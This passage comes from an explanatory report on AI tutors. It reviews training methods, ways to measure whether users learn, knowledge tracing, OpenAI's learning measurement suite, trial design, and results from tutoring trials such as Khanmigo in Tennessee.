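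Training also changed how a larger version of the tutor taught. The share of its teaching moves that asked the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22%, although the reward did not explicitly include justification. The tutor also stopped asking the student to work independently. Each training conversation covered one problem, so the tutor never benefited from stepping back. A tutor trained this way may ask good questions but never gradually reduce its support. Training it across a series of problems, with less help allowed on the later ones, might correct that.

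### How simulated students differ from people

The student models in these experiments don't learn in the ordinary sense, because their internal settings stay fixed and only the text they are given changes. They can't forget a method by the following week. They also have no reason to hurry, so they never type "idk" five times to get an answer, and the tutor gets no practice with students who do. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes that hardly any research has thoroughly checked how closely simulated students resemble real ones.

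One remedy is to build the simulators from real learners' records. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate 60 individual learners of chess, English writing or maths. They measured fidelity (how well a simulator reproduces a person's responses) and responsiveness (how readily it moves to the correct response after guidance). In chess, their simulators scored 0.51 for fidelity and 0.91 for responsiveness. GPT-5.4, prompted to imitate the same learners, scored 0.23 and 0.72.

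The responsiveness score counts accepting a correction as success, whether or not the real player would have accepted it. A simulator that scores 0.91 may therefore be easier to teach than the person it imitates. Yang and colleagues also used a simulator to train a chess tutor, which experts rated more accurate and more personalised than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. They present this as a proof of concept and didn't measure whether anyone's chess improved.

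### Learning when to help

Developers can also train only the choice of how much help to give, leaving the assistant's wording unchanged. Because there are only a few options, records from real people can provide enough training data.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first collected decisions from 142 people who had to pick the better of two exercise plans for fictional clients. The software randomly varied the help they got between nothing, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, and a recommendation on request. The reward was

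*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*,

where *p* is 1 if the person got the current question right, *d* is 1 if they later answered a question on the same concept correctly without AI, and λ is the weight on that later answer. From the records, the researchers estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run value of giving help *a* in situation *s*, by repeatedly applying the update

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

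*s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the kinds of help *a*′ available there. α sets how far each record shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The finished system gives whichever help has the highest value. The researchers set both λ and γ to 0 when optimizing for accuracy, and λ to 1 and γ to 0.99 when optimizing for learning.

In experiments with 316 and 964 new people, the accuracy system reliably raised accuracy while people had the AI. The learning system led to higher unassisted scores later than the accuracy system did, but only in the first experiment and only among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. In that experiment, the learning system also did no better than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think the learning signal was weak and that none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people.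 The accuracy gain would probably be smaller in a real product, because the software in the experiments had information about when the AI's recommendation was wrong, which a real product wouldn't have.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed a system for tasks such as driving, where software can share the controls. Ordinary shared control blends the learner's steering with an expert system's. It prevents crashes, but learners may not be able to tell which movements were their own. Proximal State Nudging instead steers them towards situations where they have most to learn. It compares several possible short paths and begins the one with the highest score:

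*J*(τ) = *w*₁ × (1/*T*) Σ φ(*s*ᵢ) + *w*₂ × *R*(τ).

The sum runs over the *T* states *s*ᵢ in a path τ, where each state is a position and speed. *R*(τ) measures how well the path accomplishes the task. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ were both 0.5. The learnability of a state, φ(*s*), is the average reward people get with help starting from that state minus the average they get without it, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The method also reduces help where learnability is high by multiplying the expert's share of control by 1 − φ(*s*). If the expert normally has 80% of the control and φ is 0.75, its share falls to 20%.

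This formula assumes that people learn most where help most improves their performance. Srivastava and colleagues expect hopeless situations to score low because the learner would fail even with help. But a strong expert system might rescue a novice from a skid that the novice has no chance of learning to control that day, and the formula would rate that skid as highly learnable.

Sixty people took part in a driving-simulator test of Proximal State Nudging, 30 on a racetrack and 30 parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with the method, ten with ordinary shared control and ten alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

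| Measure | Compared with ordinary shared control | Compared with practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: improvement in unassisted lap time | About 5 times as large | Significantly smaller |
| Racing: similarity to an expert and smoothness | Greater improvement, but not clearly beyond chance | Significantly greater improvement |
| Racing: collisions in practice | Similarly low | Fewer than half as many |
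| Parking: unassisted improvement from an unfamiliar angle | More than 7 times as large | Larger |
| Parking: collisions in practice | More | Significantly fewer |

From the familiar parking angle, the differences in improvement were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The large multiples are hard to interpret, because seven times a tiny improvement can still be small. By the usual rule of thumb, a study with groups of ten can reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or larger. The software also used a fixed map of learnable states built from other novices' driving, so it didn't adapt as each person improved. Each session took about an hour, and no later test measured what people retained.

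The results are reasonable evidence that a learner can practise more safely than alone and still keep most of the benefit. Srivastava and colleagues suggest extending the method to coding, where an assistant could vary how much it supplies, from a word to a line to a whole function.

### Scoring the tutor or testing the learner

Developers usually compare trained tutors on benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. In a typical one, the model writes the next turn in a recorded lesson stopped halfway, and an automatic scorer compares it with the human teacher's. The best tutor trained by Macina and colleagues beat the teacher 89% of the time on one set of lessons. But a 2025 tutor by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, which they also tested, won 67% of the time even though it gave away the solution in 83% of full conversations. A high score on single turns therefore doesn't show that a tutor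 will leave students to solve the problem themselves.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported any result for the learner or the task.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to training on real learning outcomes. In a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools, all students had the same chatbot, instructed to withhold answers until they had made a real effort. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

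The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling from their chats and their attempts at the code. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and assigned the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted result. The researchers had calibrated these predictions on real students in an earlier pilot.

On a written exam without AI, the students with adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher than the other group. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled and excluded the rest for dropping out, suspected cheating or other reasons. Dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the groups. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an effect this small takes about 700 students per group, nearly twice as many as the trial had, so the estimate could be somewhat high.

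The trial supports training software to choose what a student practises next. It doesn't test whether training can improve what a tutor says, because the chatbot's behaviour came from written instructions. Training the wording on real exam results would be much harder, because five months of tutoring produces hundreds of messages per student but only one exam mark, and that isn't enough to tell which messages helped.

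## How can a product measure whether its users are learning?

The most direct way to measure learning is to give users a new task without the AI, after enough time for them to forget whatever they haven't really learned. Such tests are slow and expensive, so a product team will also want cheaper signals it can collect every day. Before relying on a signal, the team needs to know how well it matches the results of the slow test and how it could rise without anyone learning more.

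### Six measures, from most to least direct

The team behind the junior programmer's debugging assistant could use any of these measures.

| Measure | What the programmer does | Cost | Main way of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed unassisted test | Finds a similar bug alone a month later | Supervision, payment for coming back, a month's wait | Users ask another AI, or the team drills the test questions |
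| Transfer task | Finds a counting error alone in a different language or a spreadsheet | Experts have to write and mark new kinds of task | The team practises the "new" tasks with users until they are familiar |
| Immediate unassisted test | Finds a similar bug alone straight after the lesson | A few minutes per session | The assistant explains the tested point just beforehand |
| Falling need for help | Asks for fewer hints with each new loop bug | Almost nothing, because logs record the requests | The team hides the help button or sets easier tasks |
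| Signals in conversations | Suggests where the bug is when asking about it | Software to label messages, and people to check the labels | The assistant prompts users for the phrases that the software counts |
| Self-report | Rates how much they learned | One question | The assistant praises users and explains things smoothly |

A delayed test works best when it is made of unfamiliar tasks. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people learn to check AI answers, sets this standard for learning to judge evidence. Suppose someone reads that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. If they have learned to ask whether a study's participants resemble the people in the claim, they should be able to do so months later, without the assistant, on a topic they never practised.

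Few studies test learners after a long delay. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors, measured only immediate gains. It notes that following a large sample for months costs more and that the AI tutors may be out of date before the results appear. A product team that releases a new version every two weeks has the same problem. The results of a delayed test can stay useful for longer if the team compares policies it will keep across versions, such as giving hints before fixes.

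A product can test learning with less effort by building the test into ordinary use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses maths software that makes 1 in every 30 items a randomly assigned question to check what students have retained. The software assigns these questions without using its estimate of what each student knows, so the answers can be used to check that estimate. The study found that when nobody is watching, students now spend less time on problems that AI can easily answer, and that they retain less of that material in supervised tests without AI. An unsupervised check could have missed this drop in retention, because students can paste the retention question into a chatbot too.

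Delayed tests also help users learn, because recalling something is practice. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after an AI-assisted lesson. Those who practised recalling the material at intervals did better on the final test than those who directed their own study with AI. So if only one version of a product includes regular quizzes, the quizzes may explain its users' better scores. To compare the rest of the design, the team has to give both groups the same quizzes.

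Immediate tests can be a reasonable substitute for delayed ones. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a programming task, against 69% for those without it. The students who had used AI then recalled less in a quiz without it, both immediately (41% against 53%) and after 48 hours (39% against 52%). A team that gave only the immediate quiz would have reached the same conclusion as one that waited 48 hours.

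Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also found similar results on immediate and delayed tests, this time in AI's favour. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on an immediate test without it and 0.21 SD higher a week later. With so few students, the fall from 0.28 to 0.21 could easily be due to chance.

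An immediate test that ranks product versions in the same order as a test given two days or a week later may not agree with one given after a month. For the same reason, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) treats the Turkish trial's same-day exam as evidence of very short-term performance only. A team can check its own immediate test by testing a smaller group again after a month and seeing whether both tests rank the versions in the same order.

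Self-reports can miss learning as well as exaggerate it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, access to AI raised students' test scores but didn't change how much they thought they knew.

### Estimating a skill from right and wrong answers

A fall in requests for help is hard to interpret on its own, because users may have learned, received easier tasks or stopped asking. Bayesian knowledge tracing makes better use of the same logs by estimating the probability that a learner has a particular skill and revising that estimate after each answer.

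The method starts with a prior, *P*, the estimated probability that the learner already has the skill. It also needs the probability of a slip, *s*, in which someone with the skill answers wrongly, and of a lucky guess, *g*, in which someone without it answers correctly. After a correct answer, the new estimate is

*P*(1 − *s*) / [*P*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *P*)*g*].

Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.4 probability that the programmer can spot a loop that stops too early, with *s* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.2. The programmer then finds such a bug without help. The probability that the programmer has the skill and finds the bug is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probability that the programmer lacks the skill but finds the bug is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The estimate rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. Missing the bug would have lowered it to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08.

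With AI help, people without the skill can answer correctly much more often, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of skill. If they succeed 90% of the time with the AI, as often as people who have the skill, the estimate after a correct answer is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4, the same as before. A correct answer after a hint raises the estimate, but by less than an unaided one does.

| Help before the correct answer | Chance of a correct answer without the skill | Estimate afterwards |
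|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| A hint | 0.5 (an assumed figure) | 0.55 |
| The AI's full help | 0.9 | 0.40 |

Software that treats assisted answers as unaided can greatly overestimate what a learner knows. Three correct answers in a row would raise its estimate of the probability that the learner has the skill from 0.4 to 0.75, then 0.93, then 0.98, above the 0.95 threshold that tutoring software often uses for mastery. A learner without the skill would get three in a row right 73% of the time with the AI, but less than 1% of the time by guessing.

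Knowledge tracing also allows for learning during practice. After each task, it raises the estimate from *P* to *P* + (1 − *P*)*t*, where *t* is the chance that one task teaches the skill to someone who lacks it. If *t* is 0.1, the programmer's estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.775 after the unaided answer. But this step can also raise the estimate when people only copy. Ten tasks done with the AI's full help would raise it from 0.4 to 0.79, even though the answers gave no evidence of skill, because the update applies the same *t* to every task. So a team needs a separate value of *t* for assisted tasks, which it can estimate from how people do on later tasks without help.

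The team can check the whole model the same way. For users with an estimate of 0.75, the model predicts that 72.5% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2) will get the next unaided task right. If only half do, the estimates are too high, perhaps because users are getting answers from another assistant that doesn't appear in the logs.

The standard version of knowledge tracing has two limitations that matter for a general chatbot. It assumes that people never forget, so a high estimate of a user's skill in March is weak evidence of their skill in June. It also depends on identifying the skill each task requires, which is easy for a set of algebra exercises but hard when a user pastes in 200 lines of code and asks why the totals look wrong.

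### OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a system with five components that aims to measure learning in open-ended conversations. OpenAI says it developed the suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University's SCALE Initiative (*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, 2026).

The first component is a set of written instructions that make ChatGPT follow a particular teaching approach. The other four measure what happens. "Learning interaction classifiers" search conversations, with identifying details removed, for moments when someone is learning, and label features such as engagement and error correction. "Learning quality graders" then score each moment by whether the learner achieved their objective and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles. "Longitudinal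 learning graders" check for changes over time in a person's persistence or in how they plan and monitor their studying.

The fifth component is a set of established tests and questionnaires from outside OpenAI that measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory. Students take them in ChatGPT before, during and after their period of access. Schools can also add their own evidence, including exam scores and classroom observations.

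Most of the suite therefore relies on signals in conversations, which rank near the bottom of the six measures. Some of its indicators also come close to measuring engagement. "Productive engagement", for example, covers the frequency, variety and quality of teaching interactions, so it could rise because students use ChatGPT more. "Recall" is closer to a delayed test, since it covers how accurately a learner remembers material from earlier conversations. The outside tests are more independent, but a general test of critical thinking may not show whether someone has learned to solve equations. The suite depends on exam scores from schools to show that.

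The main trial of the suite, with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18, is part of a national programme in Estonia described in Apolitical's *AI Leap*. Students use a version of ChatGPT that asks about their task before helping with it. Its developers test it against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes. The researchers plan to combine chat logs with standardised tests and to track students' motivation and persistence.

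The trial has not yet shown whether students learn more. When OpenAI announced the suite, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted the lack of published long-term results. In May, OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* described the Estonian study as a 12-month randomised trial. Apolitical reported that findings were due later in 2026. At the start of the new school year, OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* said that Tartu's researchers had presented the study at a meeting in San Francisco, but it gave no results. It called the wider evidence on AI and learning "early and mixed".

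Low take-up and universal access will make the results harder to interpret. Only 7,700 students, about 39% of the total, had activated accounts by March, and just under half of those used the app each week. If take-up stayed at that level and the app did nothing for everyone else, account holders would have to gain an average of 0.26 SD for the average across all students to rise by 0.1 SD. Estonia also made the app available to all these students in January, so the trial can't simply compare those with access and those without. Researchers could compare different versions of the app or encourage a random group to use it more, but neither Apolitical nor OpenAI specifies the comparison.

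A post on a Durham University site about AI raises the more basic objection that OpenAI is designing the measure for its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. The post points out that OpenAI called existing measures of learning inadequate after its own trial of ChatGPT's study mode found gains in only one of two subjects. The conflict of interest has grown since then. According to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*, national rollouts now use the suite from the start. The programme's first members include Greece, Kazakhstan and Jordan.

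OpenAI can reply that university researchers helped develop the suite, that it includes other people's tests and that OpenAI plans to release it publicly. That is a good answer for exam scores and third-party tests, which OpenAI can't easily shape to suit ChatGPT, but a weaker one for the graders. If OpenAI instructs the app to follow certain teaching principles and then grades conversations by similar principles, the app can score well just by following its instructions. To show that the grades measure more than compliance with instructions, Tartu and Stanford could publish how closely the grades match students' results on later exams without AI.

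### What users' messages predict

OpenAI also says it wants a way to use the suite's measurements to improve its models. A study of people playing Othello shows why conversational signals need more testing before a company uses them for that. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 111 people finished a game with an AI assistant, then finished two similar games without it. Another 100 people played all three without AI. The assistant, which ran on GPT-5.5, had access to the best next move and could either reveal it or coach the player.

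Three language models labelled each message by its purpose, such as thinking aloud or just asking what to do. A player thinking aloud might suggest a move and explain why it looked good. The labels for requests closely matched a human coder's, with agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Thinking aloud was harder to identify, with agreement of 0.62.

Players who thought aloud in a larger share of their messages tended to do better later without the AI (correlation 0.36, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.50). Asking for solutions was associated with doing worse (correlation −0.22, 95% interval −0.40 to −0.03). An earlier study by the same team, of 139 people playing Connect Four, found a similar link for thinking aloud.

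Players who asked for solutions tended to score higher while the AI was available (correlation 0.38). But players' scores with the AI were negatively correlated with their scores without it (−0.31), so a team that used assisted scores to measure learning would have tended to rank these players in the wrong order.

These correlations aren't a good enough reason to train an assistant to make people think aloud more. Li and colleagues observed how players chose to write and didn't change it. Someone who studies the board carefully may both have more to say about it and learn more from the game. Thinking aloud would then identify careful players without making anyone more careful.

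Li and colleagues tried to account for differences in skill using each player's first move without help, their confidence in it and their rating of their own ability. The link between thinking aloud and later scores remained. But those three measures barely predicted later scores even among people who never had the AI, so adjusting for them can't rule out that the link reflects differences in ability, let alone in care or interest.

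Targeting the signal could also change what it means. Suppose the debugging assistant's team finds that users who suggest a cause for a bug learn more, so it requires everyone to suggest one before getting help. Some people will type "the loop?" and wait for the fix. A larger share of messages will look like thinking aloud, but the signal will no longer separate users who have thought about the bug from those who haven't. Othello had a similar problem even without this pressure. Messages like "I'm thinking c8, is that any good?" counted as thinking aloud, but their odds of getting the best move in reply were almost seven times those of other messages in that category.

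To find out whether prompting people to think aloud helps them learn, the team would have to prompt a random half of users and test everyone later without the AI. Until then, conversational signals are more useful for finding designs worth testing than for choosing which one to release.

A survey can be informative about individuals and still mislead a product team, as the Othello players' ratings of their own success show. Within each group, players who rated their unassisted play higher also tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.4. But players who had used the AI earlier rated themselves higher than those who hadn't, although the two groups' unassisted scores were about the same. A team comparing average ratings would have wrongly concluded that using the AI had helped.

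### Planning a test that people come back for

Suppose the team wants to know whether giving hints before fixes makes programmers better at finding bugs on their own a month later. It randomly assigns new users to hints or immediate fixes and gives everyone a short unaided test before they start. A month later, it invites them all to a supervised test. Half the bugs in that test resemble ones they have practised, and half require the same skill in unfamiliar code.

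The team first has to decide how small an effect it wants to be able to detect. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. That sounds small, but Contractor and Reyes put the median effect in trials of education programmes at 0.10 SD. The rule of thumb of 16 divided by the square of the effect is a rounded version of the full formula for the number of people needed in each arm of the trial:

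*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in SDs. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect really is *d*. For *d* = 0.1, the team needs about 1,570 people per arm, or 3,140 in all. Halving the effect to 0.05 SD would quadruple that number.

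The test at the start can reduce *n* considerably because it accounts for earlier differences in skill. If its scores correlate with the final scores at *r*, the team can multiply *n* by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.7 reduces *n* from 1,570 to about 800.

Assigning whole classes or programming teams, rather than individuals, increases the number of people a trial needs. People in the same class share a teacher and often resemble each other in other ways, so each extra classmate adds less information than a stranger would. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the size of each class and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 people per class and an ICC of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4 and the trial needs about 5,300 people per arm.

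Even large trials in schools and universities can fall short of these numbers. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports on a trial of Google's Guided Learning with 1,763 students in 12 schools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exam scores. It estimated a gain of 0.32 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59, a range that includes both very small and very large gains.

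Some people won't come back for the delayed test. If 30% drop out for reasons unrelated to the product or their ability, the team can recruit about 2,240 people per arm (1,570 / 0.7) to end up with 1,570 test scores in each. Recruiting more people won't help if the product affects *who* drops out.

Suppose 100 programmers get hints and another 100 get immediate fixes. In each arm, half would score 80 on the final test and half would score 60, whichever version they used, so both arms would average 70 with an SD of 10. But hints frustrate the weaker programmers, so only 25 of those 50 return for the test, along with 45 of the 50 stronger ones. In the arm with immediate fixes, 35 from each group return.

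| | Hints | Immediate fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger programmers who return (score 80) | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Weaker programmers who return (score 60) | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Share who return | 70% | 70% |
| Average score of those who return | 72.9 | 70.0 |

Hints now appear to raise scores by 0.29 SD, nearly three times the effect the team was looking for. Both arms have the same dropout rate, so comparing the rates wouldn't reveal the problem. Dropout can also make hints look less effective than they are. If hints teach some programmers so well that they stop using the assistant and ignore the invitation, the test will miss the people who gained most.

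The best protection is to invite everyone in the original draw, including people who stopped using the assistant in the first week, and pay them to take the test. The team should then compare the starting scores of those who return in each arm. In the example, this would show that the hint arm had lost more of its weaker programmers. The comparison wouldn't detect a difference in motivation that the first test didn't measure.

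The team can also work out how much the missing scores could matter. If 30% of each arm is missing, and the gap between the arms among the missing people differs by a third of an SD from the gap among those who return, the true result will differ from the measured one by 0.1 SD. A difference of a third of an SD is quite plausible, so before inviting thousands more users, the team may do better to pick 100 absentees at random and pay whatever it takes to get them to sit the test.

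## Do AI tutors improve what students can do alone?

AI tutors can improve how well students perform on their own, at least in the short term, when someone makes sure the students use them. When use is left up to students, most rarely open the tutor, and the gains are small and hard to attribute to the AI. One large university trial found lower grades in courses that offered an AI assistant, though there are good reasons to doubt that the assistant was the cause.

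### Trials in which students learned more

One of the largest gains comes from a Harvard physics course, where Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) taught undergraduates one lesson in class and another through an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson, as measured by a test straight afterwards. The classroom lesson was a demanding comparison because students spent it working on problems instead of listening to a lecture.

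According to The Hechinger Report, the tutor was instructed to write no more than a few sentences at a time, reveal one step per message and encourage students to try before it gave the answer. But the researchers scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom, and KQED questions whether even highly motivated Harvard students would use such a tutor regularly on their own initiative.

A 2025 trial tested Google's LearnLM for seven weeks on Eedi, an online maths platform, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a chat with a tutor. At random, either a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them and a human expert checked each one before sending it. Students with the AI drafts did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. They also did better on new topics, according to a Stanford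 review of the evidence by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026). The trial is good evidence that LearnLM can write useful messages, but not that it can do so safely without an expert checking them.

Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that suggests to human tutors what to say next during online maths lessons, so pupils never talk to the AI themselves. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils over two months. Pupils whose tutors had the suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was largest for pupils of the least experienced tutors.

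Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, an AI maths tutor that students message on WhatsApp, in 11 Ghanaian schools, which set aside two sessions a week for it. The maths scores of students who used Rori grew by about 0.36 standard deviations more than those of students who didn't.

OpenAI's own trial of study mode had mixed results. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some had one of two versions of study mode for a nominal 40 minutes before each exam, while the rest used sources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance, and technical problems had shortened some students' study time.

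The 15% gain is hard to compare with results from other trials because OpenAI didn't publish the spread of scores. If the comparison group averaged 60 out of 100, the gain would be 9 points, which is 0.9 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 10 points but only 0.36 if it is 25. Students also weren't rewarded for doing well in the exam. Like the microeconomics trial, a small independent trial in Taiwan also favored study mode. Walker and colleagues report that, among 90 tenth-graders, those who used study mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who had feedback from classmates or no extra help.

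| Trial | Who started the conversation | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | Researchers, in supervised sessions | Test straight after the lesson | About twice the gain from class |
| LearnLM with Eedi | The platform, after a revealing mistake | Students' answers after the chat, including on new topics | At least as good as with human tutors |
| Tutor CoPilot | A human tutor | Mastery of each lesson's topic | 4 percentage points higher |
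| Rori | Schools, in two weekly sessions | Growth in maths scores | 0.36 SD higher |
| Study mode | Researchers, in timed sessions | Exams after studying | About 15% higher in one subject, unclear in the other |

All five trials scored the answers students gave on their own after the help, but none shows whether the gains lasted for months. The trials also didn't require students to decide, during ordinary schoolwork, that they were stuck and should ask a chatbot.

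### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low tested what happens when students have to decide whether to use an AI tutor. Their trial used Khanmigo, a coaching tutor that responds to the problem a student is working on. Khan Academy, a non-profit with free online lessons and exercises, launched it in 2023 as one of the first tutors based on a large language model in American schools. For most of the trial, students opened Khanmigo by clicking an icon or a suggested request, such as "Tutor Me", beside the exercise.

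The trial covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The students were behind in maths and already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Students in the other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other maths software.

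Educational software most often fails because students never log in. This set-up removed that problem because the sessions were compulsory, the software was free and a teacher was in the room. Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, while the others hardly used it.

The trial's outcome was students' scores on MAP, a standardised maths test that the district gives all students three times a year. In the first year, the programme raised scores by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second year, when students practised more, it raised them by 0.08 SD. The average over both years was 0.06 SD a year, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial's planned main estimate, the gain within a single term, was 0.04 SD, or 1.3 percentile ranks, and did reach that threshold.

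These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the many students who left remedial maths once they caught up. In the second year, the average student assigned to the programme was in the sessions for about 60% of the terms studied. If the programme helped students only while they attended, the effect of a full year of active participation would be 0.14 SD (0.084 / 0.6).

Khan Academy's exercises alone, without Khanmigo, could explain all of this gain. Eames and colleagues (2026) used the same test to study Khan Academy without the AI. They estimated that each hour of practice in a year raised scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The Tennessee students averaged 10.8 hours of practice in the second year. At those rates, practice alone would have raised their scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD, a range that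 includes the measured effect of 0.08 SD.

That comparison is indirect because Eames and colleagues relied on natural differences between classrooms, and the Tennessee trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The tutor may still have contributed a little. The gain as a whole also calls for caution, because Khan Academy uses students' MAP scores to choose their exercises, so the practice may suit that test unusually well. Results from Tennessee's state maths test, which has no such link, are still to come.

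### How students used Khanmigo

The best reason to think the tutor contributed little is that students rarely messaged it. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students in the second year to records of their exercises. Although 96% of these students sent Khanmigo at least one message, the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

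| What students sent during maths exercises | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request, such as for help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off the subject, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

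The short answers are ambiguous because Khanmigo's questions invite them. A student who types "48" may be doing as little as possible or may have worked hard to get that answer. The requests for answers are clearer signs of low effort. One student told Khanmigo to give the solution because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again.

Oreopoulos and Low also checked whether students who chatted more improved more. Each extra chat per week was associated with scores 0.006 SD higher, but the association disappeared when they controlled for how many skills students had mastered. They see this as a sign that practice matters rather than chatting. But if Khanmigo helps students, it presumably does so by helping them master skills, so controlling for mastery would hide the benefit. The comparison is also limited because students chose how much to chat, and those who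 needed the most help may have asked most often.

### Sal Khan's reading and the redesign

Khan Academy's founder, Khan, reads the results more favourably in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He treats 0.14 SD as the key result and argues that the headline figures understate the effect. He points out that most comparison schools were using rival software, so the trial measured Khan Academy's benefit over existing tools rather than over no software. This is a fair point, and it makes a small positive effect more impressive.

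Khan's account of the 0.14 SD is less accurate. The researchers got that figure by rescaling the 0.08 SD on the assumption that the benefit stops when a student leaves, so it is too high if students who left kept some benefit. Khan writes that they isolated the students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year, but they avoided this because it would have biased the comparison. Students leave when they catch up, so if the programme works, the treated students who remain are disproportionately the ones it helped least. A district deciding whether to buy the programme should expect an effect nearer 0.08 SD, for about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring produces 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars.

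Khan doesn't dispute that students rarely used the AI, and had already told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for most of them. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of students with access engage with it, counting both ordinary use and compulsory sessions like those in Tennessee.

Khan Academy has therefore redesigned Khanmigo to start the conversation itself. The new version guides students through assignments, offers help when they seem to need it, and behaves differently before and after a student has attempted a problem. It also has data on which skills a student has mastered and can suggest reviewing an earlier one. Khan Academy planned to give this version to all its partner school districts in summer 2026, after the Tennessee trial had ended.

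Evidence from the trial suggests that opening the tutor automatically won't be enough. On 29 January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made a first change of this kind by having Khanmigo open by default shortly after an exercise loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. The full redesign goes much further, so this result doesn't show that it will fail.

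The second comes from a separate experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues with 6,997 students in the same district. They built their own maths practice software and randomly gave some students an AI tutor called Numi, which appeared after a mistake and worked through the problem with them. The other students could see a worked solution, which FutureEd notes is easy to skim without finding out what went wrong. The researchers also required a random group of students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

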